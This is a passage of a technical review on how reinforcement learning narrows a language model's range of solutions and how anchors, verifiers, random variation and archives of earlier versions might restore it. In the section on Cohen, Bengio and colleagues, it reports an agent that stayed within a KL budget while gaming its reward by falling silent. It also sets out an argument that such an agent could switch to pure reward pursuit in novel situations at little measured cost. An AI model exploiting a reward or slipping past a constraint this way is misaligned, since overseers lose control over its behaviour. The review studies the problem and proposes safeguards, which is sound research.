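A narrowed model can also lose some of its capacity to improve. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions for 2 passes and another for 32. After this training, the second copy was slightly more accurate, but its average token entropy was 0.024, against 0.184 for the first. It then gained less from reinforcement learning, which raised its average accuracy over eight benchmarks to 14.9%, compared with 17.0% for the first copy.

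Reinforcement learning moved the weights much less than the long imitation training had, so it did not remove the distortions by itself.

Liu and colleagues repaired the over-trained copy in two steps before starting reinforcement learning. First they averaged all its weights equally with the base model's. Then, to find the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence, they ran both models on the same answers and picked the tokens where their entropies differed most. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each neuron had contributed to the over-trained model's choice of token, and reset the top 1% of neurons to their base-model values.

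After reinforcement learning, the averaged model reached 17.0%, and the model with both repairs reached 17.5%. The final score depended on the size of the repair. Resetting 4% of neurons per token instead of 1% lowered it to 15.6%, and keeping 60% of the over-trained weights in the average, without any resets, gave 15.8%. In a second experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model using software tools, the full repair raised the final average only from 52.5% to 53.9%.

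The repair at first lowered the model's average accuracy, from 10.0% to 5.4% before reinforcement learning. An agent that judged the repair by its immediate score would reject it, much as an agent that underestimates an untried option rejects a worthwhile test of it. An agent would accept the repair only if it expected to learn more afterwards.

These scores measure accuracy, so they show that the model regained its ability to improve, but not whether it regained particular solutions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both steps need the base model and leave recovery without it to future work.

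### Keeping the base model's answers in view

Another group of methods uses the anchor throughout training. The usual KL penalty averages over outputs from the policy in training, so it rarely touches an option that the policy has almost dropped. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes this. The forward KL divergence,

KL(π0‖π) = Σ π0(y) log [π0(y)/π(y)],

averages over outputs from the base model. With a weight of η, it moves each logit at the rate η(π0_a − π_a), and here the option's own probability no longer multiplies the correction. In the three-option example with a weight of 0.2, B's logit rises by about 0.04 per unit of time, some 30 times as fast as with the usual penalty. If B had fallen to one in a million, the forward penalty would still push it at 0.04, while the usual one would push it at about 0.000003.

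In the theory, the forward penalty comes closest to fixing slow recovery, but it works only with outputs saved from before the narrowing. Those outputs can include the base model's mistakes. In the example, the base model chose the bad option half the time, so the penalty raises the probability of that option too.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) save only correct answers. Before training, they sample the starting model eight times on each problem. Problems it nearly always solves go into a rehearsal set with correct answers, and training on this set serves only to keep the model close to those answers. On all other problems, the model trains for reward with no divergence penalty. They tried both forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares two distributions with their average. The version that needs less computation uses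 a file of saved answers to keep the model close to the old one, so the training run never has to load the old model.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On the Bird benchmark, its pass@16 was 75.0% before training, 67.7% after ordinary GRPO and 72.4% after GRPO with the JS penalty. The penalty therefore prevented nearly two-thirds of the loss. It also raised accuracy on the single most likely answer to 62.8%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary GRPO. The effect was larger on mathematics, which the training did not cover. GRPO reduced the average score with many attempts from 60.4% to 52.4%, while the forward penalty left it at 61.0%.

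Li and colleagues also varied the amount of rehearsal. Under a stricter rule that rehearsed only the 8% of problems solved in all eight attempts, pass@16 was still 73.5%. When they used the whole training set for both rehearsal and reward, pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They suspect that in this setting the model could satisfy both objectives by copying the saved answers.

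The usual KL penalty averaged 48.5% on the mathematics tests, worse than no penalty. Li and colleagues blame its tendency to concentrate on a single high-probability solution. But the theorem shows that in a bandit, the ideal policy under this penalty keeps both good options. The problem may be how real training approaches that policy, with a small penalty estimated only from the model's own samples.

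*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects the base model's plausible next tokens without preserving their exact probabilities. Training on a mistake usually shifts probability towards tokens that are already dominant. The method counters this by adding a pull towards the eight tokens to which the base model gives the highest probability at that point, excluding the wrong one. Correct answers train as usual, so the model can still become more confident.

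Wang and colleagues chose eight after checking the base model against worked solutions. The model's most likely next token matched the written solution 84% of the time, and one of its top eight matched 97%. They infer that following only the top token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths, but a token that differs from one written solution may begin another valid one.

The anchored method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@K on five mathematics benchmarks from 76.6% with GRPO to 78.1%, slightly above the base model's 77.0%. Llama-3.2-3B lost more under GRPO, falling from 55.1% to 43.8%. The anchored method scored 47.1%, making up less than a third of that loss, and an ordinary KL penalty scored almost the same, 47.0%. In one training run, token entropy fell early with both GRPO and the anchored method, then rose again only with the anchor. But the anchor's pull on each token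 is proportional to the token's current probability, so it is weakest on the tokens that most need to be made more likely.

### Learning from a teacher

Minimizing forward KL on saved answers means making those answers as probable as possible, because the rest of the KL term is constant. This is closely related to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The forward-KL version of Li and colleagues' method therefore combines reinforcement learning with distillation from an earlier checkpoint.

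A student model's gains depend on the answers it imitates. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had one model imitate answers from another trained with reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher's balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones, even though imitation usually causes more forgetting. By the same reasoning, a narrow teacher would pass on its narrowness, while a varied one, such as Zhou and Li's Countdown solver, could supply options the student had lost or never had.

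Developers already combine reinforcement learning with distillation. Lambert's course slides, *Q&A 3*, describe NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as adding distillation in several domains to a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages. Here the student generates its own attempts and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to their tokens. The teacher's probabilities can therefore favor a different next token even where the student would almost never choose it.

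Lambert also largely agrees with a common explanation of why RLVR often omits the KL penalty. Developers originally used the penalty to stop models from exploiting an unreliable reward, and a reward that checks answers automatically seems to need less protection. By that reasoning, the penalty is unnecessary when the reward is sound, but a sound reward does nothing to keep equally good solutions in use.

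### How much the anchors recovered

| Method | Anchor | Result | When the anchor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging (Dang and colleagues) | Checkpoint after one pass of imitation | Almost all lost pass@k, with higher pass@1 | After the narrowing |
| Hindsight merging (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Earlier training checkpoint | Pass@10 higher by 20–50% | After the narrowing |
| Averaging and neuron resets (Liu and colleagues) | Base weights | Accuracy after further training 17.5%, against 14.9% without repair | After the narrowing |
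| Rehearsal with JS penalty (Li and colleagues) | Saved correct answers | Pass@16 of 72.4%, against 67.7% with GRPO and 75.0% at the start | During training |
| Pull towards likely tokens (Wang and colleagues) | Base model's top eight tokens | Llama pass@K of 47.1%, against 43.8% with GRPO and 55.1% at the start | During training |

The methods in the table can't be ranked, because the models, tests and measures differ. But all the methods that start from an already narrowed model reuse old weights, and the narrowing they repaired came largely from supervised training. The two penalties were applied to models that still had their variety, so they mostly prevented losses. The forward-KL calculation suggests that saved answers could also repair a collapsed policy, but Li and colleagues did not start from a collapsed policy.

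The experiments also show only that an anchor can be enough for recovery. Researchers used the old weights or answers because they had them at hand. To show that an anchor is necessary, someone would have to try to recover the same losses without one and fail. The comparisons with temperature are only a small part of such a test.

### A reference that moves

The strongest counterexample is NVIDIA's ProRL, the long course of RLVR that produced ProRL-1.5B. According to *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the second version of the method trained for more than 3,000 steps in five domains, and both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving. The training periodically replaces the reference policy with a more recent version of the model, so the KL penalty no longer pulls the model towards the original base model, yet the range of problems it can solve still grows.

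Whether the moving reference still counts as an anchor depends on when an option was lost. In ideal training, each stage multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r/β). After n stages, with the reference reset after each one, the policy is

π_n(y) = π0(y) · exp(n·r(y)/β) / Z.

With perfect updates, the moving reference would pass the base model's variety on from stage to stage. The original model stays in the formula after every reset, so two equally good solutions keep their original proportions while errors become steadily rarer.

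Real updates are imperfect, and each reset makes the latest imbalance the new reference. With resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the policy can move in one stage but not how far it can move in total. Suppose A starts at 60% and B at 40%, and that A's odds against B double in each stage before the penalty stops them. With a fixed reference, the odds stop at 3 to 1, and B keeps 25%. With a reset after each stage, the odds reach 384 to 1 after eight stages, and B falls to about 0.3%.

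Anchoring to a recent copy of the policy can therefore restore only options lost after the copy was made, because options lost earlier are just as rare in the copy.

ProRL's gains still weaken the claim that a model learning from its own attempts can only lose options. But in Wu and colleagues' comparison, a later version of ProRL-1.5B lost more correct answers than it gained, which shows that long training with a moving reference can add options without restoring old ones. Such training also relies on problems and automatic checks that people supply. In a later post, NVIDIA presents BroRL, a successor to ProRL, as a way past the performance plateaus that can follow long training.

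A model may stay near its starting point even without a reference model to hold it there. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Imitation training to the same skill on the new task caused much more forgetting. Across both kinds of training, the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification task.

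Their explanation is that each update only reweights outputs the current model already produces, so reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to where it began. This helps a model whose outputs start out varied, but a run that began from a collapsed policy would tend to stay close to it for the same reason.

These results seem to conflict with the losses that Li and colleagues found in mathematics after training on database queries. Differences in how the two groups measured performance may explain much of the conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues used ordinary benchmark scores, while Li and colleagues counted successes over as many as 64 attempts, which makes the loss of rarer solutions easier to see.

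### How little a nearby anchor may restrain

Even a fixed anchor that contains the right options may not keep the agent using them. The theorem about proportions applies only to options with equal rewards. If the reward favours one behaviour strongly enough, the agent can make it dominant while keeping its KL divergence from the base model fairly small.

If the base model shows a behaviour with probability p, an agent that always shows it but otherwise acts like the base model has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base model, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 attempts, and 20 nats is enough for one it shows once in about 485 million.

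Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received more reward for higher ratings. The team capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

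With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long exchange of silences scored well. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's 89% of the time and judged the base model's less predictable 96% of the time. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently, but the base model still won 85% of the comparisons.

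The behaviour became narrow even though a fixed anchor was in place throughout. Longer conversations did not dilute the effect, although the same budget allowed less divergence per token. With a budget of 20 nats, empty replies made up a larger share of the longer conversations. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The theoretical argument concerns a base model that predicts people's behaviour by ideal Bayesian reasoning. Even if the people it imitates would never do X, the base model gives X some small probability because it has seen only finite data. An agent that stays close to the base model may therefore do X. The KL divergence from the agent to the base model can be zero while the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite.

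The problem is worst in new situations. For every hypothesis about how people behave, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward. No evidence from before the event can separate the two, just as no observation along the usual path could expose a dogmatic prior. The second hypothesis is less probable only because it takes a slightly longer program to describe. If the extra length is Δ bits, the agent can switch to near-optimal pursuit of its reward while adding at most about Δ bits of KL divergence. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

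Real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports only parts of the argument. For example, the silent teacher was simple and well rewarded, but its simplicity did not result from its being optimal.

They propose a more cautious anchor that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates. If one of these hypotheses is true, an agent close to this anchor is at least as close to the people themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a large model. Unlike the other anchors, it would exclude any action that a plausible hypothesis rules out, and would rely on a person to supply the useful ones.

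In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that keeping an AI close to human behaviour works only until someone wants it to do what people cannot. Another replied that rewards are also hard to extend to unfamiliar situations. The first commenter answered that rewards probably extend further, since one can reward a cure for malaria even if one cannot recognise each step towards it as something a person might do.

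One commenter also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the whole conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. That might catch the silent teacher, whose individual silences become easy to predict once the pattern is established. The commenter noted that someone would first have to test whether the base model gives such summaries a low probability.

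## Whether a system can recover using only its own outputs, random variation and a checker

A narrowed agent without an anchor, such as old weights, saved answers or a teacher, can still train on its own outputs. It may also have a verifier and a source of random numbers. These resources might be enough for recovery if the agent still has its old options and has only stopped starting them, but not if recovery always needs an anchor.

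### What a closed loop cannot learn

In a closed loop, the system itself produces every new example and every score. The usual argument that such a loop cannot recover anything relies on the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

Let X be the facts that make answers right or wrong, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits that the model carries about those facts. If the model learns about X only through D, then

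I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

The proof writes the information that D and Z carry together in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because the model adds no information about X once the data are known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to self-training. The model Z_t writes the data from which its successor Z_{t+1} learns, so

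I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Random sampling does not loosen this bound, because random numbers carry no information about X.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyze how pure self-imitation affects the variety of a model's outputs. If a successor R learns to predict the outputs of a model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q‖R), which is smallest when R equals Q, so perfect self-imitation changes nothing. If the successor instead copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, its expected diversity, measured as 1 − Σq_i², is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation. With N = 100, half the expected diversity is gone after 69 generations. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and copying that sample removes it permanently.

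A model's weights can hold information that its outputs no longer show, which makes the inequality less of an obstacle to regaining options. In Countdown, Zhou and Li's narrowed model could still finish about half of its attempts in 28 solution families that it no longer started on its own. The model needs no new information about arithmetic to regain those solutions. The inequality rules out regaining a method only if the weights keep no trace of it and the agent cannot work it out again.

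A system can work something out again more often than the theorem might suggest. In information theory, the answer to a multiplication problem adds nothing to the question, because the question fully determines it, but anyone with limited time learns something by working it out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can create more of it. The paper points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman without learning from any human games. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the idea to models that write their own training data, which must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model to learn from. A narrowed model that keeps repeating the same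 few solutions is likely to write data that are too simple.

AlphaZero's loop was not closed, though, because the rules of the game decided who had won.

### Models that judge their own work

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops on 48 hidden rules that each generated a string of ones and zeros. Every loop started with the same eight bits of a string and added evidence over 14 cycles. In the closed loop, the rule that currently looked best supplied each new bit. After the last cycle, the closed loop predicted the next 64 bits with 53.8% accuracy, little better than guessing, and identified 2.1% of the rules.

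When the loop instead received a bit from a random position in the true string, accuracy reached 0.990 and the loop identified 87.5% of the rules. A third loop queried the bit on which its leading candidates differed most and identified every rule. All three loops remained perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed loop had no internal sign of failure.

The outside source in this experiment supplied data instead of judging proposals. But with only two possible values, checking a guess would also reveal the right answer. Most tasks have far more possible answers, so a rejected guess reveals much less.

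A model's standards can also drift when nothing outside the loop corrects them. Li and colleagues describe a case from ongoing work in which a model judged whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer. In each round, it learned from its own earlier judgements. The responses did not change, but the model accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them, giving criticisms that looked reasonable at each step.

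Some methods have a model attempt a problem several times and reward the most common answer as if it were correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability goes to 1. Under these conditions, a model that gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time ends up always giving the wrong one.

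They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained with the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. When they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training increased its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

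However, the model did not collapse within 600 steps when it was trained on 128 problems or fewer, though it did with 512 or more. Its scores on two competition benchmarks rose after training on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, which helps on any problem where the model's most likely answer is right. A closed loop can therefore make better use of a model's existing knowledge. But it does so by favouring common answers over rare ones, which is the opposite of what an agent needs to regain a lost option.

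The arguments from agent theory suggested that a narrowed agent would not notice its loss, and one experiment partly supports this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions and another answers them, with the majority answer treated as correct (*When Updating Stops Being Learning*). Over 15 rounds, accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined. Policy entropy, the variance of the rewards and two measures of variety in the text gave no warning of the decline.

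The team then devised a measure that did, by training a small language model on the text from one round and testing how much harder the next round's text was to predict. The difference reached zero in round 3, just before the peak. An agent could run this test on itself without saved weights from before the narrowing, but the test would show only that the loop had stopped producing anything new, not what was missing.

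A model can sometimes act as its own verifier. In another experiment by He and colleagues, a model checked its own Countdown solutions, and its accuracy kept improving without a collapse. Checking whether an expression equals 24 is much easier than finding one that does, so the model's judgements could be more reliable than its attempts.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier that does not depend on the model opens the loop. If S is the verifier's signal, the bound that Li and colleagues derive becomes

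I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The new term is the information that the verifier's verdicts add to the model's existing knowledge. As long as this term is above zero, the model can keep learning about the task.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared several checks over five rounds of self-training. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school-level word problems, then trained on the solutions that passed. Its accuracy before training was 80.5%. Similarity is the overlap in wording between solutions to the same problem, so a higher number means less variety.

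| Solutions kept for training | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 5 | Similarity, round 1 | Similarity, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random, unchecked | 82.1% | 73.2% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Those with the majority answer | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 85.8% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Those with the correct answer and sound steps | 84.2% | 91.0% | 0.30 | 0.35 |

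The strictest check produced the most accurate model and kept the most variety, but even with that check the solutions grew more alike. Majority voting did nearly as well as checking against the correct answers, probably because a model that starts at 80% accuracy is usually right when its attempts agree.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tests more directly whether a verifier can expand what a model can solve. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs to transform strings such as names and dates. It saw two examples of what each program should do, and an exact interpreter tested its programs on those and on hidden examples. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version on the programs that passed. No larger model was involved. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one of the training runs.

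| Tasks | Model | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Success with 8 attempts rose in both rounds, but the starting model did better than the trained model with 64. The starting model also did better with 64 attempts in all four independent training runs, on both sets of tasks. The trained model solved fewer tasks even though its training data did not become less varied. As the model collected that data, the number of distinct correct programs it found per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

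Strozzi suggests that the exact verifier may be part of the reason, because it reinforces only correct programs the model already produces and does not search for new ones. Two rounds with one small model cannot establish a general limit, and ProRL's much longer training did add solutions.

The arithmetic of filtering shows why a verifier selects among proposals and does not supply them. Let a(y) be 1 if output y passes and 0 if it fails. Training on the outputs that pass moves the model towards

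π′(y) = π(y)·a(y) / Σ π(y′)·a(y′).

Filtering preserves the relative frequencies of correct methods, as the ideal KL-penalised update does. If correct method A is 900 times as likely as correct method B before filtering, it is still 900 times as likely afterwards. If B's probability is zero, it stays at zero. In practice, a rare B usually becomes even rarer relative to A, because most batches of attempts don't contain it.

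A verdict also carries little information when success is rare. If an attempt passes with probability p, the verdict carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million, because a failure is almost certain anyway. An agent that simply tests its own attempts therefore needs about a million verdicts to find a one-in-a-million solution, whereas a saved copy would provide it at once.

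An agent can manage with fewer verdicts if it can generalize from one output to others. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that it still cannot avoid the cost of generating proposals. They study a simplified class of models in which a learner draws samples from the model and asks for rewards. Let C be the largest factor by which the ideal policy π* raises the probability of any output above its starting value:

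C = max π*(y)/π0(y).

The number of samples that any algorithm in this setting needs is at least of the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the highest possible reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. The number of reward queries does not have to grow with C. If narrowing cuts the best answer's probability from one in ten to one in a million, and the penalty is weak enough for the ideal policy to give that answer nearly every time, C rises from about 10 to about a million. The verifier is just as good as before, but the agent has to generate about 100,000 times as many proposals.

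### Random variation and the price of search

Random variation can produce proposals that the policy no longer favours, but it adds no information about which of them are good, so the data-processing inequality still holds. The agent needs the verifier to tell recovered methods from mistakes, and without variation there would be nothing new to verify.

In some tasks, this is enough to recover everything. A Countdown problem with four numbers allows 24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of three operators and 5 ways of placing the brackets, so there are at most

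24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680

expressions. A computer can check them all in well under a second. An agent with a correct verifier could therefore find every solution again, however narrow its policy had become, without anything saved from before the narrowing.

Blind search becomes hopeless as solutions get longer. If a solution takes 200 steps and each step offers ten choices, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. A machine that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

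The difficulty of finding a solution depends more on what the agent has kept than on the size of the search space. The next table shows how much search it takes to find one particular 200-step solution under different assumptions.

| What the agent has | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Random choices at every step | 10²⁰⁰ attempts |
| A 90% chance of the right choice at every step | 1.4 billion attempts |
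| A random first step, then a 50% chance of finishing correctly | 20 attempts |
| Random choices, with a verifier that checks each step | At most 2,000 checks |

Random variation can therefore restore access with little compute, but restoring execution this way takes a great deal. It suits the Countdown families that Zhou and Li's model could still complete, but it would do little for Yang's collapsed problems, where execution had mostly failed.

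The variation also has to occur at the right steps. If the agent makes a random choice at 5% of its steps, only about one attempt in 30,000 gets through 200 steps without a random choice. Noise that lets the agent try a different first step would usually also spoil a later step that it could have done well.

The last row of the table shows how much more a verifier helps when it can judge unfinished work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that even simple tasks, such as generating a string that follows a formal pattern, can be intractable without a verifier. In an experiment on writing test cases for Python functions, a trained verifier helped the model reject poor tokens and back up over the last few it had written. The results were more accurate and varied, and took less computation. But many automatic checks, including most used in RLVR, judge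 only the finished answer.

A verifier that can identify correct outputs may not be able to identify the valuable ones. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) considers a system that generates every formal statement that passes a verifier. The system eventually produces every valuable statement and never a false one. If there are infinitely many correct but worthless statements, it produces infinitely many of those too. An agent that regained options this way would need another standard for choosing among them.

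### Random changes to a trained model

Researchers can also add the randomness to a model's weights. The noise stays fixed for a whole attempt, so it can shift the model's general approach without disturbing individual steps at random. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) used this method during RLVR and improved pass@k at large numbers of attempts. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) learned how much noise to add to each weight. Some groups of attempts would otherwise have given no learning signal, and this method got a signal from more of them than methods that randomize the outputs did. Both methods explore during training, so they do not show that noise can bring back options a finished model has lost.

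Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, started from finished models. They made up to 5,000 copies of a model, each with small random changes to all its weights,

θ′ = θ + σε,

where θ is the list of weights, ε is random noise from a normal distribution and σ sets its size. They scored each copy on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and let those vote on the answers to new problems. On most tasks this matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, although the reinforcement-learning models gave only one answer each. The share of random changes that helped grew with the size of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A copy that improved on one task often got worse at others, so the copies were specialists.

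The result suggests that an agent could find useful alternatives near a trained model's weights by guessing and checking, though the pretrained weights may themselves be acting as an anchor. The method achieved almost nothing near weights that had not been pretrained, and it did not help a very small pretrained model. Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue curves. Random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced many different continuations, while changes to one trained only on straight lines produced very little variety. If reinforcement learning similarly reduces the variety near a model's weights, guessing near the new weights would find fewer alternatives than guessing near the original ones.

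An agent uses an anchor if it goes back to saved pretrained weights and perturbs them, but not if it perturbs its current weights, even though those still contain much of what it learned in pretraining. Several models in the experiments had already been trained further to follow instructions, and the method improved those too. So useful variation can survive some training after pretraining, and an agent can reach it without the original weights.

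But the improvement may have little to do with what lies near the model's weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the gains, then tried leaving the weights unchanged. They gave each copy of the model a fixed set of random token preferences and added these to the scores used to choose the next token. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for randomly perturbed weights with the same number of copies. In a larger comparison with 5,000 copies, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

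Ordinary sampling with a majority vote did as well on some tasks, scoring 92.1% on Countdown against 91.7% for random weights. Selecting the best copies mattered more for weaker models, whose attempts were less reliable. Dufour and colleagues conclude that variety, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, but they do not rule out useful alternatives near the pretrained weights.

This suggests that the options are still there. A model with frozen weights can produce only what those weights already make possible, and random preferences among tokens were enough to produce much better answers. The selection step can go wrong, though. On a chemistry task, the token method scored slightly higher than random weights partly because it predicted the most common class more often.

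These experiments all measured accuracy after a vote, not the recovery of lost options, and a vote discards rare correct methods along with rare mistakes. On one set of word problems, 19.0 percentage points of Gan and Isola's score came from putting answers the model had already found into the required format, and 12.3 came from problems it had previously got wrong.

A proper test would record which solutions a model lost in training, withhold the earlier weights, and count how many of those solutions the model recovered using random variation and a checker. Zhou and Li's high-temperature sampling comes closest, since it used only the narrowed model. It recovered less than half of the coverage lost in training, and the extra solutions appeared only while the temperature was high. The model would have to train on those solutions to make them part of its ordinary behaviour again, but training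 on whatever passes the checker would again favour the solutions it finds most often.

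## What a self-modifying system could keep to reopen its options

A system that changes its own weights, code or learning procedure could prepare for narrowing instead of searching for lost solutions afterwards. It could save copies of itself, return to one when learning stalls, or reset part of its weights, all without an outside base model, outside data or a teacher.

### An archive of earlier versions

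*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code and keeps the earlier versions. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a system that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

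The archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and some instructions. Each of the 80 iterations has four steps.

1. Pick a parent. The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. Edit. A language model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
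3. Test. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. Store. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If s is an agent's score and c is the number of its working offspring, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

1 / [(1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5))) · (1 + c)].

An agent that scores 0.50 and already has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that scores 0.20 and has none gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it as a parent. Each new offspring makes an agent less likely to be the next parent, so neglected agents can still be chosen. In policy-gradient learning, by contrast, an option that the agent often chooses and is rewarded for becomes still more likely.

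On SWE-bench, a set of tasks that require changes to existing Python software, the best score rose from 0.20 to 0.50. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have dropped both.

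Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, so it always edited its latest working version. Rong He (2026) reanalysed the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* and found that the system without an archive never scored above 0.233 in 80 iterations.

### How much selection explains

There is little evidence in the logs that the main run succeeded because the agents learned from their failures. The system picks the failed task that prompts each edit at random, so edits can be checked for whether they repaired that task more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical SWE-bench edit in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

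Edits with no benefit on average can still produce steady progress if the system keeps only the good ones. In the main run, He estimates, the true effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. If a system made ten such edits to copies of one agent and kept the best, it would gain about 10 points on average, assuming the effects follow a bell curve and the scores are accurate. Three rounds would take it from 20% to about 50%.

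Simulations of the three SWE-bench runs, in which edits had an average effect of zero, came close to the real results.

| Run | Highest score observed | Median highest score in simulation (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| With archive, agents edit themselves | 0.50 | 0.51 (0.37–0.65) |
| With archive, the first agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 (0.31–0.59) |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.23–0.27) |

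The simulations took their settings from the same runs, so they show that selection over such edits could have produced the results but don't establish that it did. They also don't isolate the effect of the archive, because the no-archive version accepted every working edit and so lacked selection by score as well as stored versions. A system that kept only its best version so far might have done much better than 0.233.

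The noise estimate is based on the assumption that all the variation in the no-archive run is measurement error. If so, the edits in that run had no real effects to select among, and its score would probably have stayed flat even with an archive.

Self-editing did help in one respect, because more of the attempts produced a working agent that the system could select. On SWE-bench, 49% did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit.

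### Archives outside programming

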